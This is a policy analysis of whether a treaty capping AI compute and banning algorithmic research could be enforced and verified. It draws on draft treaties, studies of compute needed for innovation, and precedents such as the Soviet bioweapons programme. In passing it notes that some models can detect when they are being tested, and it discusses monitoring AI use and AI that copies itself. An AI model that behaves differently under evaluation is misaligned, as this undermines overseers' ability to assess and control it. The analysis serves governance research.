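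A government that broke the agreement could recruit some of its best researchers, give them whatever chips it had hidden, and share the unpublished methods its companies already had. But those researchers couldn't openly build on the work of colleagues abroad. The "Secret Sauce" paper finds that a meaningful part of the gains in efficiency is specific to particular developers, so methods may spread more slowly than people assume. A research ban could plausibly make a limit last several years instead of a year or two, but only if governments can enforce the ban.

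### AI that does AI research

People have done most of the research on algorithms so far, but AI systems are starting to do more of it. If this continues, better AI will speed up the search for better algorithms, which will in turn produce better AI. How long a treaty could hold depends partly on whether this loop could sustain itself on a fixed stock of chips.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models this case, with no growth in computing or in the number of human researchers. He concludes that for an intelligence explosion, AI has to learn new kinds of research task and reduce the computing it needs for each task, both fast enough. Reducing the computing per task isn't enough alone, because the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. If AI learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips have to cover more work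 and the number of artificial researchers doesn't grow.

Tadepalli finds from past trends that the range of tasks is probably growing fast enough. Efficiency is barely above the threshold. Each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and the loop needs at least 2 times to sustain itself. When he varied the inputs in 200,000 simulations, the loop sustained itself in 49% of them, but he warns against reading this as a probability because the inputs are so uncertain. The yearly gain in efficiency accounts for more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs combined.

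A cap on training compute would weaken the loop but would not remove either kind of improvement. Tadepalli uses an estimate that better software, rather than more computing, accounts for 46% of the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. If that estimate is right, capability would keep growing at nearly half its former pace after computing stopped growing, at least until the easy gains ran out.

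Cunningham and colleagues try to measure how much AI progress now speeds up AI research. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and calculate that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by 15% for AI progress to keep accelerating by itself. They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since early 2025. That figure is probably too high, because it relies on an estimate by Anthropic staff that AI had made them four times as productive. But the gain per point seems to be rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

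Neither result settles whether a shortage of computing would stop the loop. New ideas have to be tested, and many that work in small experiments fail in large ones. A million artificial researchers would make little progress if they all had to wait for the same chips. Ho expects this bottleneck to be strong, though he puts the chance of a 100,000-fold software gain in a single year at about 15%. Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing needed for experiments. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing, but their findings were inconclusive. Scher says nobody has publicly established how far computing limits frontier research.

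The companies' own figures for 2026 don't settle it either:

- Anthropic's staff put their productivity gain from AI at about fourfold. A survey of technical workers by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found 1.4- to twofold, and both figures are self-reported.
- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. More code does not necessarily mean more progress.
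- Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, but it used its own models to make the ratings.
- OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That measures how much AI it uses and says little about the results.

Some outside evidence points to the same trend. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool, merged code that represented very high effort on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. All this suggests that AI is speeding up research, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

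An agreement would be much easier to keep if it came into force before AI could do most AI research, because after that a violator would no longer need to recruit many people. Scher sees one advantage in automation, since closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring human researchers. But anyone can copy an AI system, and small ones run on home computers.

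### Lowering the limits

Governments could respond to better algorithms by tightening the limits. If efficiency triples each year, the limit of 16 H100s for an unmonitored cluster would have to fall to about 5 after one year, 2 after two years and 0.6 after three to give the same protection. The cap on training would have to fall from 10^24 FLOP to about 4 × 10^22 over the same three years. If efficiency grew sixfold each year, the cluster limit would drop below a single H100 within two years.

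A limit set below the computing power of one chip would cover machines in ordinary offices, university departments and eventually homes. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that controls on computing would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

Officials would also have to know how far to lower the limits. They could test published methods, but they couldn't adjust for better ones that a covert project might have. To be safe, they could assume fast progress, as Scher and colleagues do when they set a low cap at the start. If the cap were 1% of the compute used in the leader's last training run, a developer obeying it could match the leader in about four years if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, or in about one year if they became 60 times as efficient.

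Restricting research would make a limit much easier to sustain. If the yearly gain fell to 1.2-fold, the 16-chip limit would only have to drop to about 9 chips after three years. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some research restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months. That seems a little pessimistic if algorithms improve at the historical rate, but reasonable at the faster rates.

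### What would take the option away

Barnett, who works at MIRI and helped write its draft treaty, looks beyond algorithms to everything that could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to. He sorts these developments by how hard they would be to undo:

| How hard to undo | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | better algorithms; far more efficient kinds of AI; training or releasing a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing AI that can run and copy itself without people |
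| Difficult | losing track of chips or of chip production; training spread over many small sites; research restrictions that fail; a society that depends on AI; a less favourable balance of power |
| Reversible | ways around chip monitoring; the political influence of AI companies; states that refuse inspections; weak enforcement |

The items in the first row are mostly information. A government can reopen a building to inspectors, but it can't make people forget a training method. Models are almost as hard to take back. The best openly available ones take up about a terabyte, small enough for an ordinary hard drive, and normal training leaves copies on many chips. A developer that deleted a dangerous model couldn't prove to a rival that every copy was gone.

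Barnett calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause a catastrophe itself, could substantially help to build a model that could, or could be modified to do either. Training such a model might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it might take only a few. Once it existed, inspectors would have to control how people used small clusters as well as what they trained on large ones. A model that could automate AI research would be especially hard to contain, because it could keep improving algorithms without any large training run.

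He admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are and concludes that governments should act early. That reasoning would apply in any year, so it can't show that 2027 is the last chance. But the steps he wants now are fairly cheap. Governments would track chips, keep the supply chain concentrated, fund research into monitoring and find out what AI companies are building. None of this commits them to a halt, and the case for it holds even if they have more time than he fears.

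### Whether a few years would be worth having

On Carlsmith's figures, a limit that held for only two years could easily be worth having. Each year of delay would have to lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.75 percentage points to benefit people now alive, and by 0.1 points to benefit civilisation. For a limit that lasted 2.2 years, those thresholds come to about 1.7 and 0.2 points. Two years of safety research might well achieve reductions of that size if the danger is close to the levels that worry advocates of a pause. If the danger is below 1.7%, no amount of research could make the delay worthwhile for people now alive.

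Bostrom's argument about the downsides of delay is weaker against a limit of this kind than against a permanent ban, because he would accept a delay of a few years, and on the more hopeful estimates a limit could be enforced for roughly that long. Carlsmith would accept a longer delay, but his accepting it can't make the limit hold for longer. For the next few years the two positions recommend much the same thing, provided that researchers use the time well. Carlsmith thinks that even limited or temporary restraint could make a significant difference, though he accepts that the downsides could outweigh the benefits in some cases.

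The losses from delay also keep growing after a covert project has caught up. The countries that kept the agreement are still giving up the benefits of better AI, but they no longer have a lead that gives them time to work on safety. They might not notice that this has happened, because a project that had stayed hidden until then could remain hidden.

### The jump when a pause ends

The AI Futures Project worries about chips piling up during a pause, and better algorithms could pile up too. Carlsmith calls such a build-up an overhang and fears that its release could harm a society that had not adapted to it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. If that continued through a three-year pause while algorithms improved threefold a year, developers would end the pause with 36 times as much computing power and algorithms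 27 times as efficient. Their effective computing power would be almost a thousand times greater, and they might use it within months. Without a pause, the same growth would be spread over three years, leaving time to notice problems.

An agreement that limited chip production and research would let fewer chips and new methods accumulate before the limit was lifted. But methods that need scale could make the jump in capabilities afterward harder to predict. During the pause, researchers might find ideas that looked unremarkable under the cap but worked far better with a hundred times the computing power. This dependence on scale might help a limit last, but it would then also make the limit riskier to lift.

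The parties could raise the cap in small steps and test the new models at each one, but if they spread a thousandfold increase over three years, AI would still improve about as fast as it did before the pause. For slower progress, they would have to raise the cap more gradually and keep the agreement in force for longer, while each of them had a growing stock of idle chips that it could use to train larger models.

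## Which research would be banned, and who would decide?

A ban on research could make a limit last longer, but researchers can't obey it and inspectors can't check it until they know what it forbids. Scher, who has catalogued ways to verify such a ban, leaves open what it should cover but notes that some definitions would be easier to check than others. If an agreement forbade all new training, inspectors would only have to tell training apart from inference. A ban on research that makes frontier AI more capable would be harder to apply, because experiments with different aims can look the same from outside the data centre.

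### Why restrict research at all?

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. They included restrictions in their draft treaty because steady improvements in algorithms would eventually let home computers train dangerous AI, regardless of any cap on computing power. They doubt that governments could monitor all those machines, and think it would be wrong to try.

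Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computing needed for training by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. If another idea of that size appeared while the treaty was in force, 16 unmonitored H100s could do in a little over three months what would otherwise take them two years. Officials would at least have some warning that their thresholds were getting out of date if progress were steady, but they might have none before a jump.

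Their last reason concerns alternatives to deep learning, the training of large neural networks that underlies today's models. They expect these alternatives to need far less computing, so limits on chips would do little to stop them. People learn from much less data than current models do, which suggests that more efficient methods exist. This is the most speculative of the reasons, because nobody has yet built an alternative that works as well as deep learning. It also widens the ban the most, since officials could extend the ban to brain-inspired AI, evolutionary algorithms and older AI programmed with explicit rules.

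### What the draft treaty would restrict

Article VIII of the draft restricts research that would materially advance AI toward superintelligence or undermine verification. It lists four kinds:

- better training methods that would significantly increase the capabilities of general-purpose AI or dramatically reduce the computing it needs
- methods for training AI across scattered sites that inspectors don't monitor, or for getting around the training cap
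- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The items on chips are meant to keep inspections effective. More efficient chips use less electricity for the same work, so a data centre full of them would be easier to hide.

Under the draft, officials would class each restricted activity as either controlled or banned. Controlled research could continue, but governments would have to monitor it and open it to international review. Countries would have to prevent banned research, and could not fund, teach or publish it, or supply chips for it. The draft does not say which activities belong in which class, so officials would decide which research could continue.

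The draft permits and encourages research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks. It exempts only work that does not advance "general cognitive capabilities", a term it does not define.

Scher and colleagues say that treaties often use numerical caps because numbers prevent disputes over wording, but Article VIII has no numbers. Two governments can agree on whether a training run passed 10^24 FLOP and still disagree about whether a 30% reduction in computing is "dramatic".

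### Who could change the list

Every member country would have a representative in the Research Controls division of the treaty's technical body. The division would tell researchers what was legal and revise the definitions as the field changed. In an emergency, the body's director-general could extend the restrictions at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it.

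The United States and China could each use their veto on the council to stop the other from quietly loosening the rules. But either could also block a new restriction, and a government whose scientists had secretly found a better training method would have a good reason to do so.

MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would have a 15-member council decide by majority vote which research to ban. Neither superpower could block a change alone, so the ban could more easily keep up with new research. That would probably also make both superpowers less willing to sign.

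The annotated draft is also much broader. It restricts any improvement in the methods for creating frontier models that makes AI more capable or more efficient, however small the gain, and all research into kinds of AI beyond machine learning. Officials would no longer have to judge whether an improvement was significant, but they would have to restrict a lot of ordinary computer science. The list still leaves out methods, such as prompting, that get more from a model without retraining it. MIRI has published two lists of very different breadth, which suggests that even the ban's advocates have not settled how far it should reach.

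### Safety research that makes AI more capable

A researcher who works out how a model solves problems may learn how to catch it deceiving people, and also how to make it solve problems faster. When the AI Futures Project modelled its proposals for American regulation, it assumed that a company using 25% of its computing for safety research would advance capabilities as much as if it had put another 5% directly into capabilities research, a spillover of about a fifth. The true share probably varies a great deal from project to project.

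Article VIII makes no general exception for safety research, although officials could approve particular training runs for safety evaluations. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith regards alignment research on real AI systems, including research done by AI, as the main thing a pause should allow. Scher and colleagues doubt that automated alignment research would work, because the first systems able to attempt it might not be good enough to solve the problem, and more capable ones might not be trustworthy. They would rather halt development before AI can automate AI research.

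Scher suggests that an agreement might limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below some threshold on tests of AI research skill. These limits would make capability research harder to automate, but they would also block the automated safety researchers that Carlsmith hopes for, because those need the same skills.

### Three ways to draw the line

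The obvious approach is to list forbidden topics, as Article VIII does. The draft combines this with the list of approved methods for training runs above 10^22 FLOP. Inspectors would refuse a new method until the technical body had approved it, so they would not have to work out what it was for.

The AI Futures Project tries to avoid having to distinguish safety research from capability research. Under its August 2026 proposal, companies would reserve a share of their computing for safety research, and auditors would check that they published the results and code. A company could still use the reserved chips to make its models more capable, but it would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The share might start at 5%, so that little harm would follow even if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and rise to 25% once the rules were working.

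These hypothetical projects show how differently the rules would work:

| Project | Forbidden topics (Article VIII) | Approved methods | Published safety computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training method that makes a model's reasoning easier to supervise and also halves the computing needed | Restricted if officials consider the saving dramatic | Not allowed in runs above 10^22 FLOP until officials approve it | Allowed if the company publishes it |
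| A method that lets a model for diagnosing disease learn from a tenth as many patient records | Legal if it works only for diagnosis, probably restricted if it also improves general-purpose models | Not allowed in runs above 10^22 FLOP without approval or a medical exception | A hospital would be outside the rule; an AI company using reserved chips would have to publish |
| A model trained with existing methods to run safety experiments on its own | Training it may be legal, but using it for banned research would not be | Allowed below the training cap, unless monitors find worrying capabilities | Allowed if the company publishes the code and results |

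The first project is the hardest case. Under Article VIII, whether it is allowed depends on how officials weigh its safety benefit against the computing it would save, and the text doesn't tell them how to do this. The annotated draft would restrict the project regardless of its benefit. With a list of approved methods, the team could at least apply for permission, but it couldn't test the method at a useful scale until officials from rival countries agreed.

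Lists of approved methods also miss a lot of research. In 2025, Peter Barnett analysed the innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and found that developers had created about half of them with fewer than eight H100s, or around 10^21 FLOP. That is well below the level at which inspectors would check for approved methods. The list could not stop anyone from inventing a new method, though it could keep that method out of large declared data centres.

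A team could also keep to a list of approved methods and still improve its model by training it on better data. Scher suggests limiting how much AI-generated data developers use, which models produce it or what subjects it covers. He admits that it would be difficult to define an improvement in data.

The third project, the automated safety researcher, exposes a weakness in all of these rules. Its training could pass inspection because it uses nothing new, yet the finished model might be able to do the research that the treaty bans. Officials would then have to monitor what people asked the model to do. Publishing the work would not solve this, because the code would help others build their own research assistants.

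The AI Futures Project also admits that if its proposal made companies publish everything, they would avoid using their best code and algorithms in safety experiments for fear of giving them away. Researchers might then study systems too different from the ones that worry them. The group would therefore let companies keep some code secret, such as code that reveals a model's design, and let researchers ask auditors for further exceptions. Auditors would see the complete records and make sure companies still published any advances in capability.

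As an alternative to publication, the group suggests letting a company keep its safety research private. Auditors would verify that it was safety research and estimate how much any discoveries would improve the company's main models. But this would require the judgement that publication was meant to avoid.

Publication seems a sensible way to fund safety research within one country, if the government also limits the rest of a company's computing. It is less suitable for an international halt, because people running a covert project could also read the results. For a halt, the list of approved methods seems the most practical of the three options, since inspectors could apply it without guessing anyone's intentions. It would need a fast way to approve safety work, and a ban on some topics to cover research too small for inspectors to check.

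### Precedents

The United States has restricted whole fields of knowledge before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons and the production of their fuel secret by default. This doctrine, known as "born secret", applies even to ideas that private researchers develop on their own. The law proved too broad for a country that wanted nuclear power, so in 1954 Congress amended it to let private companies see some of the restricted information.

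American courts have never settled whether the doctrine is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case as moot before the Supreme Court could rule.

Even when nuclear secrecy failed, anyone who learned how to build a bomb still needed enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to make. A ban on AI research would lack that second barrier, because someone who learned a better way to train AI would need only chips, which have many legal uses.

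Cryptography may be a closer comparison, because it too consists of mathematical methods with many civilian uses. Until 1996 American export rules treated it as a military technology, and Scher and colleagues say this kept private companies from developing and using it more widely. Officials have also used the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 to place hundreds of secrecy orders on patents related to cryptography. An inventor under such an order can't publish the invention and may not be allowed to use it.

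Biologists have accepted narrower limits. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, scientists agreed to voluntary guidelines for recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They ruled out some especially dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, but continued other work in the field. Carlsmith also mentions that governments have made gain-of-function research illegal, which can make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, but in the United States the limits have mostly been conditions on federal funding. Scher and colleagues likewise suggest that governments start with the funding and publication of AI research.

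The biological precedents, though they look more attractive, depend on scientists being able to name the dangerous experiments in advance, which AI researchers can rarely do. A small change to a training method might matter only when a developer combines it with other changes and much more computing power. Governments would therefore be tempted to write broad rules, as they did for nuclear weapons and cryptography, and these would probably do more damage to harmless work than the earlier rules did.

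Some of the people harmed by a ban would be researchers who lost their jobs. The International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994 after the Soviet Union collapsed, helped keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills. Scher and colleagues think a similar programme could help AI researchers, and it might cost little compared with inspecting data centres.

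### Scientific freedom

Many scientists would object to even a carefully drawn ban because it would restrict teaching and publishing as well as building machines, and would let governments decide which ideas people could discuss. Computer scientists often share their code openly, but those in high-risk fields might have to submit results for review before publishing. Scher warns that governments could use the same powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that well-meaning officials could do harm by applying the rules badly.

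Scher and colleagues reply that limiting AI development without a research ban may restrict more people, because governments would eventually have to monitor everyone's computers or give up on the limit. A ban that mainly affects one field would then be less intrusive. They hope to avoid nearly all damage outside AI, but accept that the ban may have to be somewhat broad within the field.

If the danger is as serious as the ban's supporters believe, this is a good argument for restricting a few kinds of research that would make the limit ineffective. It gives much less support to banning research into every small efficiency gain. People who think catastrophe is unlikely could reasonably reject even the narrower ban.

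A ban would be fairer if researchers knew in advance whether their projects were allowed. Scher suggests that researchers in high-risk organisations register their plans before starting, much as medical researchers submit theirs to ethics boards, and thinks automated screening could make the process much faster. Researchers with approval would then have a defence if officials later decided that the project should not have been approved. But nobody can reliably predict where research will lead, so honest researchers would sometimes discover things that the treaty forbids. The draft treaty would require governments to set up secure channels for reporting and containing such discoveries.

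## Can one country verify that another has stopped its algorithmic research?

Through reporting channels, a government would learn what honest researchers at home had discovered by accident, but it would still want evidence about researchers in rival countries. Research is much harder to see than a data centre, because developing a better training method may take only a few people with an idea, some code and enough chips to test it.

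### How many chips a discovery takes

Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) found that about half the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100s to develop. Barnett chose these two models because their developers had described in detail how they trained them. He collected 36 innovations from these descriptions and those of three earlier models in the same families. All concern pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. For each innovation, he took the paper that introduced it, added up the operations in all the experiments, and noted what hardware the researchers had.

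Half the innovations also took no more than about 10^21 FLOP, roughly the computing used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. The inventors of the transformer, for example, trained all their models on one machine with eight older chips, which together had less than a tenth of the capacity of a single H100. Eight H100s draw about as much power as an electric clothes dryer, and Scher knows of no method for reliably finding every cluster of that size in the world.

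The figure for hardware is less certain than the figure for operations. Barnett's list gives the hardware for only 23 of the 36 innovations, and 13 of those used less than eight H100s. Most of the papers that don't report their hardware describe large experiments, so the true share of innovations below eight H100s is probably lower than half. The count of operations can also understate how much hardware an innovation needed. Nine of the innovations used hardly any computing because they only made an existing calculation run faster, but testing some of them took hundreds of chips at once.

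Experiments have also been getting bigger. The number of operations used to develop a typical innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year and the amount of hardware about 2.1-fold, while the computing that a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold. All eight innovations from 2024 took more than 10^21 operations (FLOP), and seven of them took more than 6 × 10^22. If the trend continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100 chips. Inspectors would have some chance of finding a site that large.

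But these figures show what researchers used, and they may have needed much less, since most of them worked for companies with plenty of chips. At the speed that MIRI's draft treaty assumes for an H100, 16 of these chips could repeat the study's most compute-intensive set of experiments in about nine months, and the draft would leave a cluster of 16 unmonitored.

Other gaps in the study make research appear to need less computing than it does. The papers mostly leave out failed experiments, and many leave out later tests on larger models. The study can't cover methods that companies such as OpenAI and Google keep secret. It also leaves out all work done on a model after pretraining, including the reinforcement learning that trained recent models to reason through problems. Barnett's main conclusion, that limits on computing alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically, seems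 sound despite these gaps. He draws the same conclusion about American export controls, since rival states already have enough chips for algorithmic research.

### What gives researchers away

Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models. A covert team therefore has to either get more chips to test its ideas in large models, which makes the team easier to detect, or risk using methods it hasn't properly tested.

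The small number of people who can do this work also helps inspectors. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors named by six developers for their recent models. They rounded the total up to about 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies because Anthropic, xAI and some others don't publish such lists. The essential group may be far smaller. David Luan, who then ran Amazon's AGI research lab, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the budget for a frontier model. At the other extreme, about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions know the basics of machine learning. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable overall estimate.

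Governments could keep track of many of these people. The draft treaty would let American and Chinese officials interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics and monitor where they are employed. If dozens of well-known researchers left their jobs and stopped publishing, a foreign intelligence agency would probably notice.

But a covert project might not need many of them. If a ban cut the number of researchers to 1–10% of its earlier level, in line with Scher's informal estimate for research effort, 50 to 500 of the 5,000 would still be working. The upper figure is more than three times the size of Luan's group.

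If AI systems did AI research, inspectors would learn much less from watching people. A government could run a project with a handful of trusted staff, leaving foreign agencies few people to follow, interview or persuade to talk. The AI systems would still need computing power to test their ideas at scale, as well as relatively few chips to run on. Inspectors would therefore have to look almost entirely for hardware, and there might be less of it to find if the systems chose experiments better than people do and wasted less computing on ideas that fail.

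### The violators and the checks

Scher has three kinds of violator in mind:

- **Covert state projects.** A government runs a secret Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Its security is excellent, it may have hidden data centres, and inspectors may not suspect that it exists.
- **Established organisations.** Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek are very good at AI, generally obey the law and would have to deal with inspectors openly.
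- **Rogue researchers.** Academics or small groups carry on with few resources, perhaps for ideological reasons. They would make progress slowly, or by discovering a new kind of AI.

Against these he sets 28 mechanisms, which he groups by target:

| Target | Number of mechanisms | Leading mechanisms | Some of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | whistleblowers, intelligence gathering | interviews, search warrants, lie detectors, sting operations |
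| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | automated code review | resident auditors, monitoring software on work computers, signed statements from staff |
| Declared chips | 5 | checking training runs for unknown methods, monitoring what people use AI for | reviewing training data, allowing only approved models |
| Spread of models and methods | 3 | keeping AI that can do AI research from being built or spreading | protecting unpublished methods and data |

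Five of the 28 are not verification in the usual sense. For example, world leaders might declare publicly that secret AI research is a serious offence even when a superior orders it. That would prove nothing to a rival, but it might make people less willing to take part in such research.

### Whistleblowers and intelligence

To encourage whistleblowers, Scher suggests learning from an American programme that gives people who report securities fraud 10% to 30% of the penalties collected. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement would need another source of money, because a state hiding a project would be unlikely to pay a fine. Scher and colleagues also worry that rewards could look like paying citizens to betray their countries, so their draft offers asylum but no payment.

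Intelligence agencies would watch the organisations and researchers they already knew about and search for others. They could intercept communications, recruit informants, and look for unusual hiring or payments for chips. The nuclear treaties from SALT I to New START allowed each side to check on the other with its own satellites and sensors, and forbade both from interfering with those checks. The International Atomic Energy Agency also reads scientific papers for signs of undeclared nuclear work. Inspectors could read AI papers for signs of banned research, which would catch researchers who openly ignored the ban.

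A credible informant can show that a project exists, but a lack of informants doesn't prove that there isn't one. Intelligence agencies would also have less evidence to look for than they had with nuclear weapons, because AI research needs no reactor or enrichment plant. The big advantage of using informants and intelligence agencies is that governments could set up reporting channels quickly, and their agencies presumably watch foreign AI companies already.

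Interviews could also be used now, but they would be weakest at uncovering secret state projects, where they matter most. The draft lets a researcher's own government oversee the interview to prevent misconduct by foreign officials, and a researcher who worked on such a project would be unlikely to admit it in front of that government. Lie detector tests might help a little, and the CIA already requires its staff to take them, but scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

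### Automated code review

An agreement could require companies with the skills to break it to declare themselves and let an AI system read all their code, including code for experiments. The system would report only findings relevant to compliance, such as a new training algorithm, so foreign inspectors would not have to see the rest. Companies already use AI to look for bugs and security flaws in code, and Scher thinks engineers could adapt some of these tools to look for forbidden research.

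This kind of review is promising, but it isn't ready for use between rivals. It could show that the code a company submitted contained no restricted methods, but not that the company had submitted all its code. Inspectors would also need a way to confirm that every required review took place, and they would have to trust the reviewing system's judgement. To recognise a new training method, that system would need some of the research skill that an agreement might try to keep out of AI models.

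In the meantime, human auditors could work inside the companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and the draft treaty would place American and Chinese auditors in selected organisations. Companies could also have several employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no restricted research was under way. American law already requires chief executives to certify their companies' accounts, with criminal penalties for lying. Scher considers such statements cheap and easy to introduce but useless against a highly competent adversary.

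Another approach is to test the finished models. If the rules have frozen both computing and research, a company's models shouldn't get noticeably better. An unexplained improvement would suggest a violation but not prove one, because researchers can't reliably predict how capable a model should be, and some models can now detect when someone is testing them. A government could also avoid the test by keeping its best model secret.

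### Checking training runs for unknown methods

A covert team might make a discovery on a few hidden chips and then want far more computing power to use it. The draft treaty would allow only listed methods on the large clusters under inspection, so the team would not be able to use its discovery there.

Scher and colleagues point out that an unfamiliar method in the code for a training run would also be evidence of forbidden research. Reviewing that code seems the most valuable of the checks on declared chips, because it can limit what a secret laboratory achieves even if inspectors never find the laboratory.

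The check can't reveal research on hidden chips or stop a state from training a model on them. It also depends on proof that the chips ran the code that inspectors read, and engineers haven't finished the tools to provide that proof. Scher says that monitoring chip use in particular needs a lot more research and development. Training data would be even harder to review. Researchers have proposed ways to prove which data went into a model, but these aren't ready either.

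If permitted models could themselves do research, inspectors would have to monitor what people asked them to do. Many companies already use automated classifiers to detect requests for help with weapons, and adding AI research to the forbidden subjects would be fairly easy. Proving to a foreign inspector that the classifiers covered everything would be much harder. Because running a model takes few chips, much of the use would go unmonitored even if inspectors covered every large data centre.

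### Keeping research AI from spreading

The remaining mechanisms are meant to keep forbidden research difficult. If no AI system can do the work of an expert, a covert project still has to recruit experts. An agreement could try to prevent developers from building such systems, for example by limiting the amount of computer code in training data, as Scher suggests. If such systems already exist, governments could stop companies from releasing them openly and require companies to improve their security.

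These measures would gain time, but they couldn't show whether a covert project already had a capable model. Company security probably wouldn't stop a determined state from stealing one, and tests can't establish the upper limit of what a model can do. Methods are even harder to protect than models, because an algorithmic secret can be small enough for someone to remember. Scher suggests that openly available methods may be several months behind the frontier, so secrecy might delay a project by about that long if it didn't already have the leading companies' methods. The closest precedent for restricting a type of program internationally is from 2013, when about 42 states in the Wassenaar export-control arrangement agreed to control software designed for breaking into computers.

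Better security could begin now, and companies have their own reasons to want it, but it has to be in place before the most capable research models spread.

### Enforcement at home and verification abroad

A government has much stronger tools inside its own borders. It can make the research illegal, cut off its funding, search offices and put people in prison. Carlsmith thinks a serious effort usually deters people, even though the rewards for secret AI research would be unusually large. He thinks the problem would be significantly easier if each government only had to stop its own citizens.

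The draft treaty gives much of this work to national authorities. Each country would have an agency that knew the researchers in related fields, explained the rules to them and punished violations. This could work well against companies and individuals if their government wanted to stop them.

Foreign governments have to worry that a country's own government is breaking the rules. Its police would then be protecting the project, and an employee who reported it might be charged with treason. The treaty would prohibit punishing whistleblowers, but a government running a secret superintelligence project would already be committing a worse violation. Carlsmith concludes that the United States might become confident that China wasn't building new data centres and still be unable to rule out secret research on any chips that had escaped monitoring. China would have the same problem with the United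 States.

International search warrants might help with verification. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could authorise searches of buildings and computers. Researchers usually keep notes and records of their experiments, so a search could find good evidence if inspectors knew where to look. If they didn't, governments would need surveillance on a scale that Carlsmith finds frightening in itself to be highly confident that the research had stopped.

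### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Biology provides the clearest precedent for failure. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that at about the same time the Soviet government decided to build a large programme of its own around powerful new biotechnology.

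The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. In April 1974, before the treaty came into force, it created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian network that went on to employ 30,000 to 40,000 people. The network included research institutes, pilot plants and factories that could also make ordinary products. Its scientists engineered bacteria resistant to many antibiotics. According to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*, the Soviet Union broke the convention for more than fifteen years. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* (2002) describes the programme's capabilities as far beyond those of any other known programme.

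Western governments learned the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior biologist in the programme, defected to Britain in 1989 and said it was ten times larger than they had suspected. Kanatjan Alibekov, its second most senior scientist, confirmed this after defecting in 1992.

The United States may have encouraged Soviet cheating through a secret disinformation campaign in the late 1960s, which falsely suggested that it had a hidden biological weapons programme. The campaign may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* recounts that the historians Leitenberg and Zilinskas call it "a horrendous mistake". An AI agreement could have the same problem if either side bluffed about having secret capabilities,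 or failed to convince the other that it had none.

The convention had no inspectors, so its failure is weak evidence of how well inspections would work. But it does show that a state can hide a scientific project for years even when tens of thousands of people work on it. A covert AI project might need only a few hundred. Pasechnik's defection supports Scher's high opinion of whistleblowers, but it came 15 years after Biopreparat was founded. An AI limit lasting only a few years could end long before anyone came forward.

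Nor did the defections settle the matter. Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not rule out that Russia had kept parts of the programme going.

### Inspections on demand

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a more hopeful model. Any member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection of any facility or location in that country's territory. The country need not have declared the site, as the Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains, and it has no right to refuse the inspection.

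No country has ever used this power. Inspectors have made routine visits instead, and the American Chemical Society counts more than 5,500 inspections in over 80 countries between April 1997 and June 2014. These visits are cooperative and check whether a country's declarations are accurate. A similar system could work for AI companies that declare themselves, but it would not find an undeclared laboratory.

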